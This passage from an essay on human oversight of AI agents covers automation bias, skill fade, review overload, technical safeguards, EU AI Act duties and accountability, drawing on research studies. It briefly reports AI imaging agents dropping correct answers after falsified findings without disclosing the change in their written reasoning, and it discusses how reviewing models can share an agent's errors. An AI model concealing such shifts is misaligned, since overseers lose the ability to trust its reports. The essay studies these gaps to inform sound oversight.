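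Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Operators learn to diagnose a process by controlling it and seeing the results, so someone who only watches gradually loses that knowledge. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

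Bainbridge cites research finding that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to watch for problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator also has no good basis for judging which of its decisions to accept.

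The final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training. Suppose the web shop's engineer used to handle all 200 incidents a year, nearly four a week. Now she handles only the 19 that the agent can't solve, which is one or two a month, and many of them are hard. Bainbridge suggests letting operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

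Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies, and the fine timing needed to steady a chemical process matters less in software. But some newer evidence suggests that skills fade. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Different patients or the time of year could explain some of the drop, and nobody knows whether it lasted.

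### Errors that supervisors miss

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system did not flag.

Sánchez describes two experiments in which people read breast scans less accurately when the AI was wrong. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In the other experiment, ten British screeners examined breast scans with and without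 AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI had missed, the median share they detected was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Both experiments included far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

Experience sometimes protects people completely from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of the wrongly marked scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

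People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. One group switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment did not test errors of omission, which are a particular danger when a supervisor relies on an agent to report its own problems.

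Of these experiments, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to supervising an agent. In it, 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, worked on six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 18 of 35 in the second. Overall they fixed 39%, somewhat less than the half assumed in the web shop calculation at the beginning.

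Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect, the participant rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Advanced programmers did better than beginners (57% against 17%), but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

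A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that a reliable agent is hard to supervise, because its long runs of success give the supervisor few reminders to look closely.

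A supervisor who notices an error may not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors saw wrong AI estimates alongside breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work.

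### When a person and an AI do better together

Supervision also has to produce better results than the AI system working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people and AI together scored about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but about 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better on its own.

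When people outperformed the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
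| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. A short calculation shows why that becomes more important as AI improves. Suppose an AI system is right with probability a. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but wrongly overrules a share s of its correct answers. Review then improves accuracy only if

(1 − a) × c > a × s.

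If the AI is right 73% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors can overrule up to about 18% of its correct answers and still help. If the AI is right 98% of the time, that limit falls to about 1%. These limits apply when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If approving a bad deletion does far more harm than delaying a good one, the reviewer can make many more needless objections and still help.

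Skilled administrators solved far more database problems than automated systems did in DBA-Bench, so a human supervisor should help a great deal there. That advantage shrinks as the systems improve. Sánchez reviews a trial with 50 doctors in which GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on written medical cases, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little, but they evidently left much of the model's good advice unused.

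Later work suggests that the experiments in the meta-analysis gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined its 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. The estimated g was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with better results when participants also got feedback (0.30) and with worse results when they didn't (−0.31). The estimates with feedback are uncertain, and none of the studies varied feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain these results.

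Combining people and AI can also work very well. In a Swedish trial with over 105,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Sánchez proposes that AI helps most where a person can easily check its output, for example by looking at a marked spot on an image. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites supporting research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem. If this is right, the web shop's agent should give its supervisor a graph of the price lookups and payment retries rising together. She can check that in a minute, while a confident paragraph about the cause would take her much longer.

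### More work than people can review

Reviewers also have limited time. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before it is merged into the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at the company. By April 2026 the monthly average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer, and the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI.

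| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

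There was no visible drop in quality. The company reversed no larger a share of its changes than before, and there was no sign of extra bug fixes after AI-written changes. Perhaps the missing human reviews would have caught little that the AI tools missed. But these measures are coarse, and He and colleagues point out that they don't capture undiscovered defects, service failures or code that is hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

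*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among contributors who appeared to run fleets of agents, however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

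Many IT departments still want a person to initiate the actions that AI recommends. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports on a May 2026 survey by the analyst Bob Laliberte, who asked 330 IT professionals about AI in networking decisions. In the survey, 60% used AI recommendations but had a person initiate the action, and 28.5% allowed autonomous actions, up from about 20% in his earlier surveys. The most common barrier to autonomy, named by 59.7%, was trust or the time needed to validate the technology. The survey doesn't show how carefully people read a recommendation before they approve it.

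### Technical substitutes and their gaps

If people can't check everything, technical safeguards have to block some harmful actions. The simplest safeguard is narrow permissions, which would have saved PocketOS's database. But an action within the agent's permissions can still do harm, as raising the connection limit would in the second slowdown. Somebody also has to update the rules as the shop changes. Jim Frey, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, says the need to do this by hand held back earlier automation.

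An undo function lets the agent try a repair and then reverse it. This works well for changes to settings, but it can't recall a parcel, an email or leaked customer data. Restoring a database can also lose data. If the shop takes 120 orders an hour and discovers a mistake after three hours, restoring the copy from before the mistake erases the 360 orders placed since, unless the shop has recorded them elsewhere.

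With a staged release, a change reaches a small share of customers first, and software stops it if errors rise. Rare faults easily slip through. Suppose a change spoils one order in 1,000, and the first stage covers 100 orders. The chance of seeing even one failure is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

Some faults appear only under full load. The payment software's rapid retries would probably not have overloaded the database in a trial with 1% of customers.

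Formal checks can prove that a change obeys a rule, for example that no order is charged twice. They cover every case the rule describes, including unfamiliar ones, but nothing the rule's author left out. The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues passed the automatic checks for a similar reason, although those checks were simple tests, not proofs.

A second model can review far more work than people can. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model's ratings of answers to patients' questions came close to those of physicians on that particular task. The paper also warns that models may favour their own output, and that one model may repeat another's errors. Suppose 5% of an agent's repairs are wrong. If the reviewing model misses a fifth of these, 1% of all repairs are wrong but still pass review. If it misses four fifths because it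 tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, 4% are wrong but still pass.

A reviewing model may also defer to what it reads, much as people do. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), AI agents that had committed to a correct answer often gave it up after receiving a false finding, especially when the finding came as prose attributed to a radiologist. Their written reasoning did not disclose the change. Cost is another limit. An executive at Galileo, which sells cheaper monitoring, told a conference that using a large model as a judge does not scale to millions of transactions.

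These safeguards fail in different ways, so combining them can replace much routine supervision. People still have to decide what to forbid, which measurements should stop a release and what counts as correct, and revise those decisions when the business changes.

### Oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight because of what a system is used for, so better performance alone would not end the duty. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or for safety functions in electricity supply. The web shop's agent would probably not count as one. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk and the system's autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

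- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

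The first of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that this law took effect on 27 July.

Article 14 mentions automation bias, but being aware of it may not be enough to overcome it. In another trial reviewed by Sánchez, 44 doctors took a 20-hour course on AI before receiving suggestions from a language model. Those given wrong suggestions reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered ones. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made pretrial decisions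 with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

### Who answers for the result

There is a moral case for supervision even if AI makes no more mistakes than people. Someone who is denied bail or loses a job can reasonably ask for reasons, and for a person with the power to reconsider. An AI system can't pay compensation with its own money or lose a licence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for responsibility, both of which a highly accurate system can fail: the system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

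Accuracy also can't settle conflicts between legitimate interests, such as whether to accept late discounts or slow payments. The web shop's owner has the right to make that choice even if the agent is better at predicting the consequences.

This argument supports holding a person or company responsible for the outcome, but not necessarily having someone watch every action. When a protective relay disconnects part of a power grid, nobody approves it first, yet the grid operator remains responsible. The agent's owner could likewise set its limits, review its results every month and compensate customers when it fails.

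Critics of nominal oversight object that putting a person in the loop can shift blame without improving safety. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Investigators concluded that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Doctors face a similar risk. Sánchez notes that they might be liable both for following wrong AI advice and for rejecting correct advice.

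The objection is strong where supervisors have no realistic chance of catching the error, such as when they must watch a nearly faultless machine for hours or approve hundreds of changes a day, but much weaker where they have time, information and the power to refuse. Owners can find out which case applies by planting known errors in a copy of the system and counting how many the supervisor catches, as Dissanayake and colleagues did. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a live system's failure rate would destroy operators' trust in it, so these tests should not be run on the live service. Sánchez also suggests studying how often clinicians overrule the AI and how well they work without it. The overrule rate alone is ambiguous, because a supervisor who approves 1,000 repairs in a row may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. Planted errors are a way to tell which is true.
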